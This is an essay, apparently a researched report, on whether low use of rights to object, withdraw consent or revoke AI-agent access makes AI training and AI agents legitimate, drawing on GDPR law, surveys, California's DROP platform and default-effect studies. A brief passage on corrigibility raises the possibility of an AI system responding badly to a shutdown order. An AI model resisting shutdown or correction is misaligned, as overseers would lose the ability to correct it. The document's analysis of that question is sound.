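# Revocable Consent That Nobody Revokes: Does an Unused Right to Withdraw Make AI Oversight Legitimate?

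## What is being claimed when an AI system is said to rest on revocable consent?

Revocable consent is permission that the person who gave it can later withdraw. AI companies and regulators appeal to it, or to similar rights, when they explain why a system may learn from people's data or act in their name, on the grounds that anyone who dislikes the arrangement can end it. Few people do. Some observers read that as acceptance, others as a sign that the right is hard to use or little known. The question is hard to settle partly because the phrase covers several arrangements, and two everyday cases show how much these can differ.

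### A social network and a personal agent

In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (April 2025), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would train its AI models on the public posts and comments of adults in the European Union and on the questions people ask its assistant, Meta AI. It would not use private messages with friends and family or public data from the accounts of people under 18. It would notify users in the app and by email, with a link to a form they could use to object at any time.

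Suppose a woman in Lyon posts captioned photographs on a public Instagram account. If she does nothing, her posts become training data. To keep them out she has to find the form. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, traced the route that one user took on a phone in October 2026: open the account menu, go to the privacy center, press "object", and fill in a form that asks for the reason. Meta then sent an email approving the objection, and a second user who posted a similar walkthrough had the same result. (The occasion for Cole's guide was a separate change to Meta's terms for business accounts. Meta put that change on hold after protests, as Cole (2026), in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*, reported on November 5.)

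The other case concerns an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. OpenAI calls its personal agents "dots" and opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, 2026 (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, each agent has its own computer and works with the apps its user connects. The user chooses what it may do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can write their own rules for the agent and that a separate check runs before it acts.

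Suppose a subscriber connects his mail and shopping accounts to an AI agent and allows it to send messages and place orders. The agent can use the accounts until he disconnects them. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that changing an app's permission does not revoke access already granted to an account, so a subscriber who only tightens a permission may wrongly believe he has ended that access. To stop future access, he must open the settings, choose the app and disconnect the account.

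The woman in Lyon never agreed to anything, whereas the subscriber agreed explicitly and could have declined without losing anything. But once either arrangement is running, it continues if the person does nothing.

### The rights behind the phrase

The main legal source is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Consent is only one of its six lawful grounds for using personal data. Official guidance on the Romanian data protection authority's website, dataprotection.ro, treats consent as suitable only where people have control and a genuine choice. Another ground, "legitimate interests", lets an organization use data without asking, provided that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Meta relies on this ground for its AI training.

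Four articles of the GDPR matter here.

- **Article 7(3)** covers consent, meaning permission given by a statement or clear act that makes allowable something that otherwise would not be. A person may withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it was. Withdrawal works forward only: what the organization did beforehand remains lawful.
- **Article 21** covers objection, the refusal of a use that goes ahead unless one refuses. A person may object at any time, on grounds relating to her particular situation, to processing under legitimate interests. That wording explains why Meta's form asks for a reason. The organization must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Only an objection to direct marketing is unconditional.
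- **Article 17** covers erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, counts six grounds for it and five exceptions in the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). Withdrawn consent is a ground if the organization has no other legal basis for keeping the data, and so is a successful objection. Freedom of expression, legal duties and scientific research are among the exceptions.
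- **Article 22** covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The general rule is that people have a right not to be subject to them. Where a contract or explicit consent permits such a decision anyway, the person can demand human intervention, put her point of view and contest the result.

Delegation means giving an AI system authority to act on one's behalf. In practice, the subscriber ends it by using a control that the provider builds, such as one that disconnects a shopping account. The GDPR still governs the personal data that the agent handles, but disconnecting the account does not exercise any of the four rights above.

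| | Withdrawing consent | Objecting | Ending a delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came first | The person said yes | Nobody asked her | The person gave the agent authority |
| If the person does nothing | No use before the yes; continued use after it | The use goes ahead | No access before the grant; continued access after it |
| Can the other side refuse? | No | Yes, on compelling grounds, except for direct marketing | No, but the user must find the control that ends access |
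| What survives | Earlier use remains lawful | Earlier use, unless a right to erasure applies | Emails already sent, purchases already made |

Strictly speaking, the woman in Lyon has no consent to revoke, because she never gave any. She has a right to object, which is weaker in one respect because Meta could in principle contest her objection, although it has promised to honor all of them. The default is also reversed. Meta can proceed unless she objects, whereas consent would require her to agree first.

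More people may soon be in her position. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate legislation, agreed its position on a package of changes to the GDPR, which its *Digital rulebook* (2026) presented as simplification. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that a new article would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI systems on personal data under legitimate interests, without needing consent. Many providers already do this, but the legal basis is disputed. The text is not law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations follow. The Council's version refers to the right to object under Article 21. noyb's *AI*, a statement by an Austrian privacy campaign group that opposes the whole change, dismisses that reference as empty because the right would apply without it. noyb looks correct on this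 point, since Article 21 already covers everything done under legitimate interests. If the change passes, people will depend on the right to object for much of the protection they tend to assume consent gives them.

### The argument in five steps

Neither company sets out a full argument from unused rights to legitimacy. The pieces are easy to find, though. Meta calls its objection form "easy to find, read, and use", and OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a section under the heading "You're always in control". Put together with the low take-up of such rights, the reasoning runs as follows, with "withdraw" standing for all three acts in the table:

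1. Users may withdraw at any time.
2. They know this and can do it.
3. Almost none of them do.
4. So they accept the arrangement.
5. So the system is under their control and legitimate.

Users may withdraw under both the law and the product's terms, within the limits already described. The claim that almost none do can be checked against the exercise rate, the share of people holding a right who use it in a stated period. Published rates tend to be low. The serious disputes are about the other three lines.

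Whether users know of the right and can use it (2) is a factual question that a provider's assurance can't settle. Users may not read the notice they are sent, and even a short form may be four screens deep. In 2025, 32 supervisory authorities questioned organizations about erasure, and 764 replied. The EDPB listed insufficient information to the people concerned among seven recurring problems, which is some evidence that the problem is common. The exercise covered organizations of every sort and relied largely on what they reported about themselves, so it gives no figure for AI providers, but it is a reason not to assume that their users know of the right and can use it.

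The step from inaction to acceptance (4) is an inference about what people think. The woman in Lyon might have left the form alone because she likes the idea of a model that understands French slang. She could also have missed the email, meant to deal with it at the weekend, or concluded that one account makes no difference to Meta. None of these reasons leaves a trace in the company's records. Her inaction is evidence of acceptance only to the extent that she would probably have acted if she minded, and the argument includes no estimate of that probability. It relies on premise 2 instead, so any weakness in that premise also weakens every step after it.

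The last step (5) would be doubtful even if every user were content. Users have control only if using the right would change what the system does. An objection removes one person's posts from the training data but doesn't change the model, its purpose or its release. Legitimacy is the moral standing of a power to act over people, which is different from its being lawful or popular. A lawful and well-liked system can still affect people who had no say in it. For example, the subscriber's agent writes to his colleagues and reads what they wrote to him, though they delegated nothing to it.

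### Wanting, permitting and controlling

The argument gets much of its appeal from conflating evidence about what people want, moral permission, and power over a system. The evidence is psychological and statistical. When a person grants moral permission, she changes what others may do to her. Whether someone has power over a system depends on what happens when they try to change or stop it.

People often welcome something, permit it or have the power to stop it without doing or having the other two. A man may be delighted that his neighbor mowed his lawn, even though the neighbor had no permission to enter the garden. A patient may sign a consent form for an operation she dreads. Someone who sells a photograph outright permits its use but keeps no power over where it appears. The woman in Lyon has the power to halt future use of her posts, even though she never permitted the use and nobody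 knows whether she wants it.

So a low rate of withdrawal can at best be direct evidence about the first of the three, and only alongside an explanation of why people stayed. It cannot create permission by itself, and European law does not treat silence as consent. Nor does it show that people have power, because a control nobody uses might not work. A defender of the five steps can answer that the right itself supplies the power and the original sign-up supplies the permission, so inaction only has to confirm them. That is a reasonable reply for the subscriber, but it is not available for the woman in Lyon, at least regarding permission to train on her posts.

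### Revocability as a condition of delegation

The reply is strongest for AI agents, and recent work on delegation includes revocability in the definition. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether a person may let an AI agent operate her account on a platform such as a shop or a messaging service. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to authorize an automated proxy to use privileges that she already has. The delegation must be revocable because otherwise, they argue, it starts to look like handing the account over. It must also preserve identity (the agent represents the user and does not become a new account owner), stay within the user's existing permissions, and concern only how she uses the account.

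Zhang and Xu's main interest is economic. If the platform can ban agents at will, users and agent companies invest less in tools that it could shut out the next day. If users have an unconditional right to bring in agents, the agent companies spend too little on safety because other people bear part of the harm. Zhang and Xu favor a middle course in which certified agents get protected access and the platform may refuse the rest. In a simulation of a shopping platform, the value lost relative to the best possible outcome falls from 20.2% under platform control to 9.6% under certification; for a closed messaging service, it falls from 17.4% to 11.4%. They chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from a real market, so the direction of these results matters more than the size.

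Zhang and Xu make revocability one of the requirements for certification, and they want it to do more than pause the agent. Users should be able to end the agent's authority without closing the underlying account. Revoking should invalidate the agent's active credentials, stop pending actions and, where the rules require it, trigger deletion of data. Permission should be explicit and specific to a task, so that permission to compare prices does not include permission to pay. Irreversible transfers, changes to security settings and legally binding submissions should need fresh confirmation, and users should have logs of what the agent did and under what authority.

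This is a good account of what a working right to revoke would contain, but it leaves open how much an unused one proves. Zhang and Xu hold that delegation is valid only while it rests on "continuing authorization" by the account holder. For routine tasks, though, the sign that authorization continues is that she has not revoked it, so her silence is again treated as consent. A user who never opens the logs could meet all their conditions. Their simulations test 14 variants of the model, changing such things as risk, cost and bargaining strength, but none varies how often users revoke or whether they notice a reason to.

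### The same pattern in human oversight

In a human-in-the-loop design, a person must approve, or can veto, what an AI system produces or does. Like users' rights, the power to overrule the system is seldom used. If a bank employee who signs off on automated credit decisions overrules the system once in a thousand cases, the system may be very accurate, or she may have stopped reading the files. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, argue that an effective overseer needs the causal power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and procedures to follow, so a human's nominal presence is not enough. They add that a supervisor of AI agents may see only the final output, or the agents may act faster than anyone can review. These are expert judgments rather than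 measurements, but they closely match the disputed premise about knowledge and ability.

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it and does not work against them. Developers want this because a system may have faults that nobody foresaw, and someone must then be able to change it or switch it off. This power, too, may go unused for long periods. A year without a shutdown could mean that the system gave no cause for one, or that it gave cause and nobody noticed. It is also weak evidence of how the system would respond to a shutdown order, since nobody gave one.

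In both of these settings, an employee or a developer usually holds the power, while the consequences fall on others. When a bank's reviewer lets a credit decision through, that does not mean the applicant has accepted it. By not intervening, the reviewer can at most express her own judgment that the decision was sound. Any permission the bank has to decide the applicant's case must come from somewhere else.

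## How often do people withdraw, object or ask for deletion?

The five-step argument depends on the claim that almost nobody who may withdraw does so. Published figures on this seem to differ widely. In one large survey, 13% of people in the EU said they had used their right to have data deleted. Yet most of the organizations that European regulators questioned in 2025 had received no deletion requests in two years. Neither figure comes from an AI company, and both are probably about right, because one counts people and the other counts organizations.

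### What people say they have done

The most detailed survey is an old one, conducted in March 2019, ten months after the GDPR began to apply. For *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), part of the EU's regular Eurobarometer opinion polls, interviewers asked 27,524 people whether they had heard of six rights and whether they had used them. The last column is the share who had used each right divided by the share who had heard of it.

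| Right | Had heard of it | Had used it | Users among those who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to direct marketing | 59% | 24% | 41% |
| See one's own data | 65% | 18% | 28% |
| Correct wrong data | 61% | 16% | 26% |
| Have data deleted | 57% | 13% | 23% |
| Move data to another provider | 50% | 13% | 26% |
| Have a say in automated decisions | 41% | 8% | 20% |

A quarter of the population is far more than "almost nobody", especially as 14% of the respondents never used the internet. Awareness doesn't explain the ranking either, since more people had heard of the right to see their data than of the right to refuse marketing, but fewer had used it. People probably refuse marketing more often because they keep receiving messages they dislike, often with a link to stop them. They get no such reminder when a company merely stores their data.

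Of the six rights, the right to a say in automated decisions is the most closely related to AI, and its 8% is the hardest to interpret. That figure is a share of everyone interviewed, including people who had never faced such a decision and people who had faced one but didn't know a machine made it. The rate could be far higher among those who knew they had something to contest.

The survey also set no time limit, so a respondent who had written to a catalog company years earlier could truthfully answer yes. The EU's previous data protection law, from 1995, already contained some of these rights.

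*Data Protection or Data Frustration?* (Strycharz, Ausloos and Helberger, 2020) got much lower numbers by asking about specific acts. In July and August 2019, the researchers showed 1,288 Dutch adults a list of seven things a person can do under the GDPR, each with a short explanation, and 83% had done none of them. The most common act, at 8%, was asking a company not to process their data for certain purposes. Four percent had asked a search engine to remove results about them, 3% had requested their data from a company, and 2% had asked for a human to intervene in an automated decision.

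18% of Europeans said they had used the right to see their data, but a few months later only 3% of Dutch adults said they had requested theirs, and a further 5% had used a company's own tool to view it. The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the gap. A person asked about a "right to access your data" may count looking through her own profile page, whereas a question that describes a request to a company leaves less room for that. Ignorance of the law is an unlikely explanation, because the Dutch were among the best informed in the Eurobarometer, with 87% having heard of the GDPR against 67% across the EU. People are hazy about their specific rights, though. When Strycharz and colleagues mixed invented rights into a list of real ones, 70% of respondents picked the invented right to know which country stores their data, and only 16% picked the real right concerning automated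 decisions.

Strycharz and colleagues summarize a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte whose results were closer to the Eurobarometer's. Of 1,650 people in 11 countries, some outside Europe, 12% had used a right to erasure and 20% had opted out of direct marketing.

Three later European surveys measured awareness but do not appear to have repeated the 2019 question about which rights people had used. *Your rights matter* (2020), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, found that 69% of people in the EU had heard of the GDPR and 71% had heard of their national data protection authority. The European Commission's *Second report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* gives figures from the survey behind Eurobarometer's *Justice, Rights and Values* (2024), in which 72% had heard of the GDPR and 40% knew what it was, up from 36% in 2019. Eurobarometer's *The Digital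 Decade 2025* (2025) covered awareness that fundamental rights apply online. The European Commission's *Ten years GDPR* (2026) credits the law with giving Europeans "real control" over their data, but the best EU-wide evidence on whether people use their rights is more than seven years old.

### What organizations receive

Organizations' counts look quite different. The EDPB reported that most of the 764 organizations that answered the regulators' 2025 questionnaire on erasure had received no requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. The numbers were low even though many authorities had deliberately picked organizations with a lot of data or sensitive data. Nineteen chose some that held data on more than a million people.

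The same document calls erasure one of the most frequently exercised data protection rights. It is also the most common subject of the final decisions that European regulators reach together in cross-border cases, with more than 500 on their public register. Erasure can still be rare overall if people seldom exercise any of these rights, and requests can be concentrated at a few companies while most others get none.

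The sample is a poor guide to consumer technology, however. Regulators contacted 7,943 organizations using methods that varied by country, so the 764 that replied are not a random sample. Of those, 431 were public bodies, about half of them local authorities. Local authorities often have a legal duty to keep their records, and the EDPB observed that citizens dealing with public services seem less likely than customers to ask for erasure. Four regulators that contacted very large numbers of organizations had response rates between 0.6% and 14%. One suspected reason was that some organizations had no procedure for handling or recording requests. Those organizations may not know how many requests they received.

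Even with perfect records, surveys would show much higher rates than organizations' counts. In an imaginary town of 10,000 adults served by 500 organizations, suppose each adult has data with 50 of them, which makes 500,000 pairings of a person with an organization. If 13% of the adults have ever asked one organization to delete their data, they have made 1,300 requests, covering 0.26% of the pairings. Spread over ten years, that is 130 requests a year among 500 organizations, so most would receive none in a typical year even if the requests were evenly distributed. If most of the requests went to twenty famous companies, hundreds of organizations could go a decade without one.

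Differences over what counts as a request widen the gap. Some organizations told regulators that letting people delete an account satisfied the right to erasure, although the organizations kept the data in their internal systems. A customer who deleted her account might tell a pollster that she had used her right, while the company recorded no request. Someone who clicks "unsubscribe" has objected to marketing, but the employee who counts objections may never learn of it.

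The pairing of one person with one organization is the right unit for the argument about legitimacy, because Meta's claim to the posts of the woman in Lyon depends on what she does about Meta, not on what she has done about her bank. But a low rate per pairing doesn't mean people are passive. Someone who deals with 50 organizations and confronts one of them every few years is fairly active by ordinary standards, yet the other 49 could still cite her silence as acceptance.

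### California before and after a single form

The closest thing to an experiment comes from California, where the law lets residents tell data brokers to delete the information they hold about them. Data brokers are businesses that collect and sell personal information people did not give them directly. Until this year, residents had to contact each broker separately. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) reviewed disclosures of 2024 requests from about 570 brokers in the state's 2026 registry. Of these, 145 had received no deletion requests and another 130 had received fewer than 100, which together is nearly half the registry.

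At the other extreme, a location data company called Cuebiq disclosed 26 million deletion requests, equal to about two-thirds of California's population. A senior vice president explained that the number included advertising opt-outs and requests passed on by upstream partners. Much of the total therefore reflects opt-outs passed between companies, and many of the people counted may never have heard of Cuebiq.

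It is just as hard to infer acceptance when a broker receives no requests. Most consumers have never heard of many of these companies, Justin Sherman of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told Bloomberg Government, so they wouldn't know to send them a request.

On January 1, 2026, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), where a resident can submit a single request that goes to every registered data broker. According to agency figures reported in PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*, the average request takes eight minutes, and about 98% of people who try to verify their California residency succeed. At eight minutes per company, contacting 570 brokers one by one would take 76 hours.

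Sign-up counts are public. The January count comes from CalPrivacy (2026), the February count from PPC Land, and the June count from CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026). The August statement comes from MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026), and the latest figure comes from Smalley's *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026). The shares below are based on a state population of 39,529,000, from the California Department of Finance's *E-6. Population Estimates and Components of Change by County* (2026).

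| Date in 2026 | People signed up (more than) | Share of residents | New sign-ups per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 176,000 | 0.4% | about 6,800 |
| February 27 | 242,000 | 0.6% | about 2,100 |
| June 2 | 300,000 | 0.8% | about 600 |
| August 25 | 500,000 | 1.3% | about 2,400 |
| November 24 | 600,000 | 1.5% | about 1,100 |

The daily rates are rough because the agency tends to announce round numbers once it has passed them. The resident population also includes small children. The November share is 1.7% when measured against the roughly 35 million Californians who use the internet.

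A broker that received fewer than 100 deletion requests in 2024 now has to check its files against a list of more than 600,000 people, over 6,000 times as many. Demand for deletion cannot have grown nearly that much in two years. Many of the people on the list would presumably have wanted that broker to delete their data in 2024 but did not know its name or have 76 hours to spare. So the old zeros and double-digit counts were very weak evidence of whether people accepted what brokers did.

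The change is modest relative to the population, since 98.5% of residents have not signed up. The registry counts requests at each broker, and one person may have written to several, so nobody knows how many people sent requests in 2024. Without that number, we can't work out how many more people the single form brought in.

The timing of sign-ups suggests that effect and publicity matter too. Sign-ups dwindled in the spring, then jumped around August 1, when brokers had to start processing requests. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) put the total at over 325,000 in July, so around 175,000 people joined between then and August 25, more than from late January to July. The form was no easier in August than in April, but the right had started to have an effect and the deadline brought it into the news. Paid advertising is a weaker explanation for the jump, because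 the agency's $7.9 million marketing contract was due to expire in June, although its outreach continued. CalPrivacy now puts the average at more than 200 deletions per user. Tobin (2026) points out in *The Fine Print*, on a privacy app's blog, that the agency has described such deletions as "reported" by the brokers, so the figure depends on their own accounts.

Tom Kemp, CalPrivacy's executive director, took the first 300,000 sign-ups to show how strongly Californians value their privacy. But Jason Bier, general counsel of the data broker Adstra, told Bloomberg Government that he saw a disconnect between what regulators think consumers want and what consumers really want. The count can't settle this because it doesn't show why other residents didn't sign up. Some may be reluctant to type their phone number and date of birth into another website.

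The agency's staff think obstacles remain. Anderson and McCulloh (2026) listed consumer confusion about rights and choices among the main themes of more than 40 written comments in *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights*, a November 2026 presentation to the agency's board. They also noted that a state law will require browser developers, from January 1, 2027, to offer a setting that automatically sends websites an opt-out signal. If many people use it, companies could record huge numbers of opt-outs from users who made one choice in a menu and never thought about those companies again, and Cuebiq's 26 million would look less unusual.

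### Is "almost nobody" true?

Few people ask a typical organization to delete their data, and so far few have used DROP. People more often refuse marketing or change their privacy settings. In a Eurobarometer survey from early 2019, 24% of people in the EU said they had refused marketing, and 56% of social network users said they had tried to change the default privacy settings on their profile. Of those who tried, 72% found it easy.

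Changing a privacy setting, unlike requesting erasure, is not the exercise of a legal right, but it closely resembles what AI companies usually offer, which is a switch in a menu. An estimate of how many people switch off AI training would be a small fraction of 1% if based on erasure requests, and half if based on privacy settings. Half is surely too high for one switch in one year, because the survey counted people who had ever tried to change any such setting. A few percent and 20% are both believable, and they would support very different conclusions about how people regard the arrangement.

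### The missing figures for AI

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and LinkedIn all let at least some users refuse to have their data train AI models. The companies could replace guesswork by publishing the share of users who refuse, but none of them appears to do so. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that many AI tools collect people's interactions by default. To opt out, a person who uses several of these tools has to find the right control in each.

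OpenAI, at least, can count the users who opt out of sharing their messages for training. OpenAI's *Data download* describes a research sample of 1.8 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2024 to December 2025 that excludes these users, so the company must be able to identify them. OpenAI already publishes statistics on ChatGPT use by region and user group, some running to the third quarter of 2026, and its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* describes the project as an effort to give researchers and policymakers "the best data". An opt-out rate would fit naturally among these statistics. German health insurers have published a similar figure, reporting how many people objected to the country's electronic patient record.

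OpenAI's sample covers only people who left training switched on, and outsiders don't know how many switched it off. If 1% did, their absence would hardly affect the results. If 15% did, and they were disproportionately lawyers, doctors and others with confidential work, the sample would give a distorted picture of how people use ChatGPT at work.

The missing rate matters more for the claim of control, because only the providers hold the records that would test it. Without a rate, critics cannot show that the switch is too hard to find, and a provider's defenders cannot cite low use as a sign of acceptance, since nobody outside the company knows whether use is low. For AI training, the third step of the argument is therefore an assumption, even if a plausible one.

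A single opt-out rate would need careful definition. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes several ways to keep data out of training. A user can turn training off in ChatGPT's settings, use a Temporary Chat for one sensitive conversation, or opt out through a privacy portal, which, unlike the ChatGPT setting, also covers the video app Sora. Counting only people who change that setting would miss those who rely on Temporary Chat. OpenAI does not train on data from business products unless the customer opts in, so including business users in the denominator would make the opt-out rate look lower than it is among people who have to opt out.

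A count at each stage would be even better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company emails a million users about a new use of their data, and that 200,000 open the message, 10,000 reach the objection form and 6,000 submit it. The exercise rate is 0.6%, which a press office could present as near-universal acceptance, but 80% of users never opened the email, and 60% of those who reached the form objected. The 60% would exaggerate opposition, since people who look for the form tend to be those who want to object. Even so, the counts would show how many of the people who didn't object had never opened the email. A survey of German Meta users has asked about their wishes, which is valuable, but it cannot show where in the process people drop out.

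The major providers also do not appear to report how often users disconnect a mail or shopping account from connected apps and AI agents, or how long a connection lasts. ChatGPT Plus subscribers have had OpenAI's agents for only a few days, so a disconnection rate for them would mean little yet. App connections have existed for longer, so providers could report on those now.

Revocations should be counted per connection, because a subscriber who links his mail, his calendar and a shop and later removes the shop has revoked one permission and kept two. A useful report would also separate connections that people still use from those they have forgotten. If a subscriber tries his agent for a month and never opens it again, but leaves his accounts connected, he counts as one of the many users who never revoked, and the agent still has permission to read his mail.

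## How far do defaults and screen design decide the outcome?

The forgotten agent keeps its access to the subscriber's mail by default, which means the access continues unless the subscriber does something. Researchers have measured the effect of defaults for more than two decades, mostly in pensions, organ donation and cookie banners. Changing the default or removing a button shifted the share of people who agreed by a few percentage points in some experiments and by more than eighty in others.

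### Why people stay put

The simplest explanation for why people stay is effort. Finding a form, logging in and giving a reason all take time, so people withdraw only if they mind enough to take the trouble. If effort were the only reason people stayed, low use of a right would at least show that few people minded strongly. An easier process would then lead many of those who had stayed to withdraw, as California's single deletion form apparently did.

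That reasoning fails when people don't notice they have a choice. Someone who never noticed the email about AI training can't weigh the trouble of objecting, however much she would mind, and a shorter form doesn't help her. Other people notice but put off objecting. The effort comes today and the benefit comes later, so tomorrow always looks like a better day to do it. Some of the people who stay for this reason would tell a pollster that they mean to leave, and a deadline can get them to act.

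Other people read a default as advice. Those who trust the organization assume it had a good reason for the setting and, if they have no firm view of their own, tend to keep it. Those who distrust the organization may do the opposite. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, also favors whatever is already in place. A subscriber who disconnects an agent that has handled his mail for a month feels a loss that someone who never connected one does not.

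Lin and Strulov-Shlain's *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* reports a large experiment in which people valued their Facebook data 22% less when they had to opt out of sharing it than when they had to opt in. This pattern fits loss aversion, though advice could also produce it. Suggested prices had a larger effect. Valuations were 37% lower among people who saw a range of $0 to $50 than among those who saw $50 to $100.

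Effort, inattention and postponement keep a person from acting on her wishes without changing them. Advice and loss aversion can change the wishes themselves, so a person who stays because of them may be sincerely content with the arrangement but might have been just as content with the opposite one.

### Organ donors and pension savers

Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Some were told that residents were not organ donors unless they signed up, and 42% chose to donate. Others were told that residents were donors unless they opted out, and 82% remained donors. A third group had to choose with no answer filled in, and 79% agreed to donate. Changing the answer took one click, so effort explains little of the gap between the two defaults. In this case, the donation rate under the opt-out default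 was very close to the rate when people had to choose, and the rate under the opt-in default was far below it, but nobody could have known this without the third group.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared organ donation across countries. In Germany, where people had to sign up, 12% had consented to donate, while in Austria, which counted everyone who had not objected as consenting, the figure was 99.98%. The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for other differences between countries, they estimated that an opt-out rule raised the number of donors by about 16%. Transplants also depend on hospitals and on the relatives doctors consult, so near-universal recorded consent did not lead to a similarly large increase in donations.

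*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) is the classic study of pension defaults. It examined a large American company that began to enroll new employees in its retirement plan automatically but let them opt out. Of those hired in the year after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, who had had longer to sign up. Most of the automatically enrolled savers also kept the default contribution of 3% of pay and the default fund. Hardly anyone had picked that combination for themselves, so it is hard to read its popularity among these savers as a considered preference for 3%.

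*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. The average effect of a default was 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise take-up of an option from 50% to 75%, but results varied widely. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones, and they had more influence when people could read them as advice or felt that they already owned the default option.

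Averages like this one are probably too high, because journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed more than 200 studies of nudges (changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open). Correcting for publication bias cut the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the corrected evidence was inconclusive. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided this bias by using all the trials that two large American nudge units had run. Those trials raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for trials published in academic journals.

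But very few of the nudge units' trials changed a default. Most tested changes like reworded letters and reminders, so they provide little evidence about defaults. Selective publication also doesn't easily explain the pension result, since other employers saw large jumps in participation when they made the same change. Defaults probably deserve more confidence than most nudges, but 0.68 is best treated as a generous estimate.

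Pension researchers have also had to lower their estimates of how much automatic enrollment raises saving. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi and colleagues (2024) followed savers in nine American retirement plans for longer than earlier researchers had. Workers who had to enroll themselves often did so eventually, and many automatically enrolled workers changed jobs and withdrew the money. In the long run, automatic enrollment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income.

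So a default can lose much of its effect when people get repeated occasions to reconsider, such as a monthly payslip. The woman in Lyon gets no monthly statement of what Meta has used, so her default may last longer than a pension default.

### The missing button

Cookie banners are the closest everyday equivalent to an AI consent screen. Cookies are small files that let websites and advertisers recognize a browser, and EU law requires consent for those that a site doesn't strictly need. Because millions of people see these banners, researchers can vary the design and observe how people respond.

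Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested cookie banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site over four months. In the most informative comparison, the banner listed several purposes for cookies, each with a checkbox that was empty for some visitors and already ticked for others. Of the visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 0.16% accepted when the boxes were empty and 83.55% when they were ticked. Utz and colleagues then checked about three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other websites, and found acceptance rates of 5.59% with empty boxes and 98.84% with ticked ones.

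Those percentages leave out most visitors. Roughly two-thirds of the people who saw either version neither accepted everything nor declined everything, and most ignored the banner. Among everyone who saw the pre-ticked boxes, about 30% of phone users and 10% of desktop users accepted all cookies. The gap is still large, because fewer than one in a thousand accepted all cookies when they had to tick the boxes themselves.

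When Utz and colleagues asked visitors why they had or hadn't clicked on the cookie banner, 44 of the 61 who had clicked said that it annoyed them, and 16 thought the site wouldn't work otherwise. Of the 49 who had not clicked, 20 had not seen the banner, nine thought that clicking would have no effect, and only six said they did not care. Few visitors answered the survey, so these numbers can't be taken to represent all visitors, but indifference was far from the most common reason given. Some visitors were determined enough to make the five or six extra clicks needed to refuse cookies when the boxes were already ticked, and almost as many people refused this way as when a "decline" button was available.

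In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) tested a subtler change by giving 40 people in the United States, mostly students, a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants could still refuse on a later screen, but 93.1% of their interactions never went past the first. Putting more detailed controls on the first screen lowered acceptance by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, young and well educated, and the researchers had told participants to answer according to their preferences, which probably made them more attentive than usual.

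A larger experiment has since supported the direction of that result but complicated the estimate of its size. In *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), 563 Americans installed a browser extension that showed them six banner designs at random, first on 20 assigned websites and then during a week of their own browsing. During that week, people shown a neutral banner accepted all cookies 61% of the time, rejected them all 14% of the time and closed the banner without choosing 22% of the time. Hiding the reject button cut rejections by two-thirds but raised acceptance by only 5 percentage points. Hiding the accept button had a far greater effect, because most people had been using it. Changing the colors or order of the buttons made little difference.

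| Change to the banner | Result | Measured among |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes already ticked instead of empty (Utz and colleagues) | Accepting all: 0.16% → 83.55% | Visitors who accepted or declined everything |
| No reject button on the first screen (Nouwens and colleagues) | Accepting all: up 22–23 points | Pop-ups that people answered |
| No reject button on the first screen (Farronato and colleagues) | Rejecting all: 14% → about 5% | Banners in a week of ordinary browsing |
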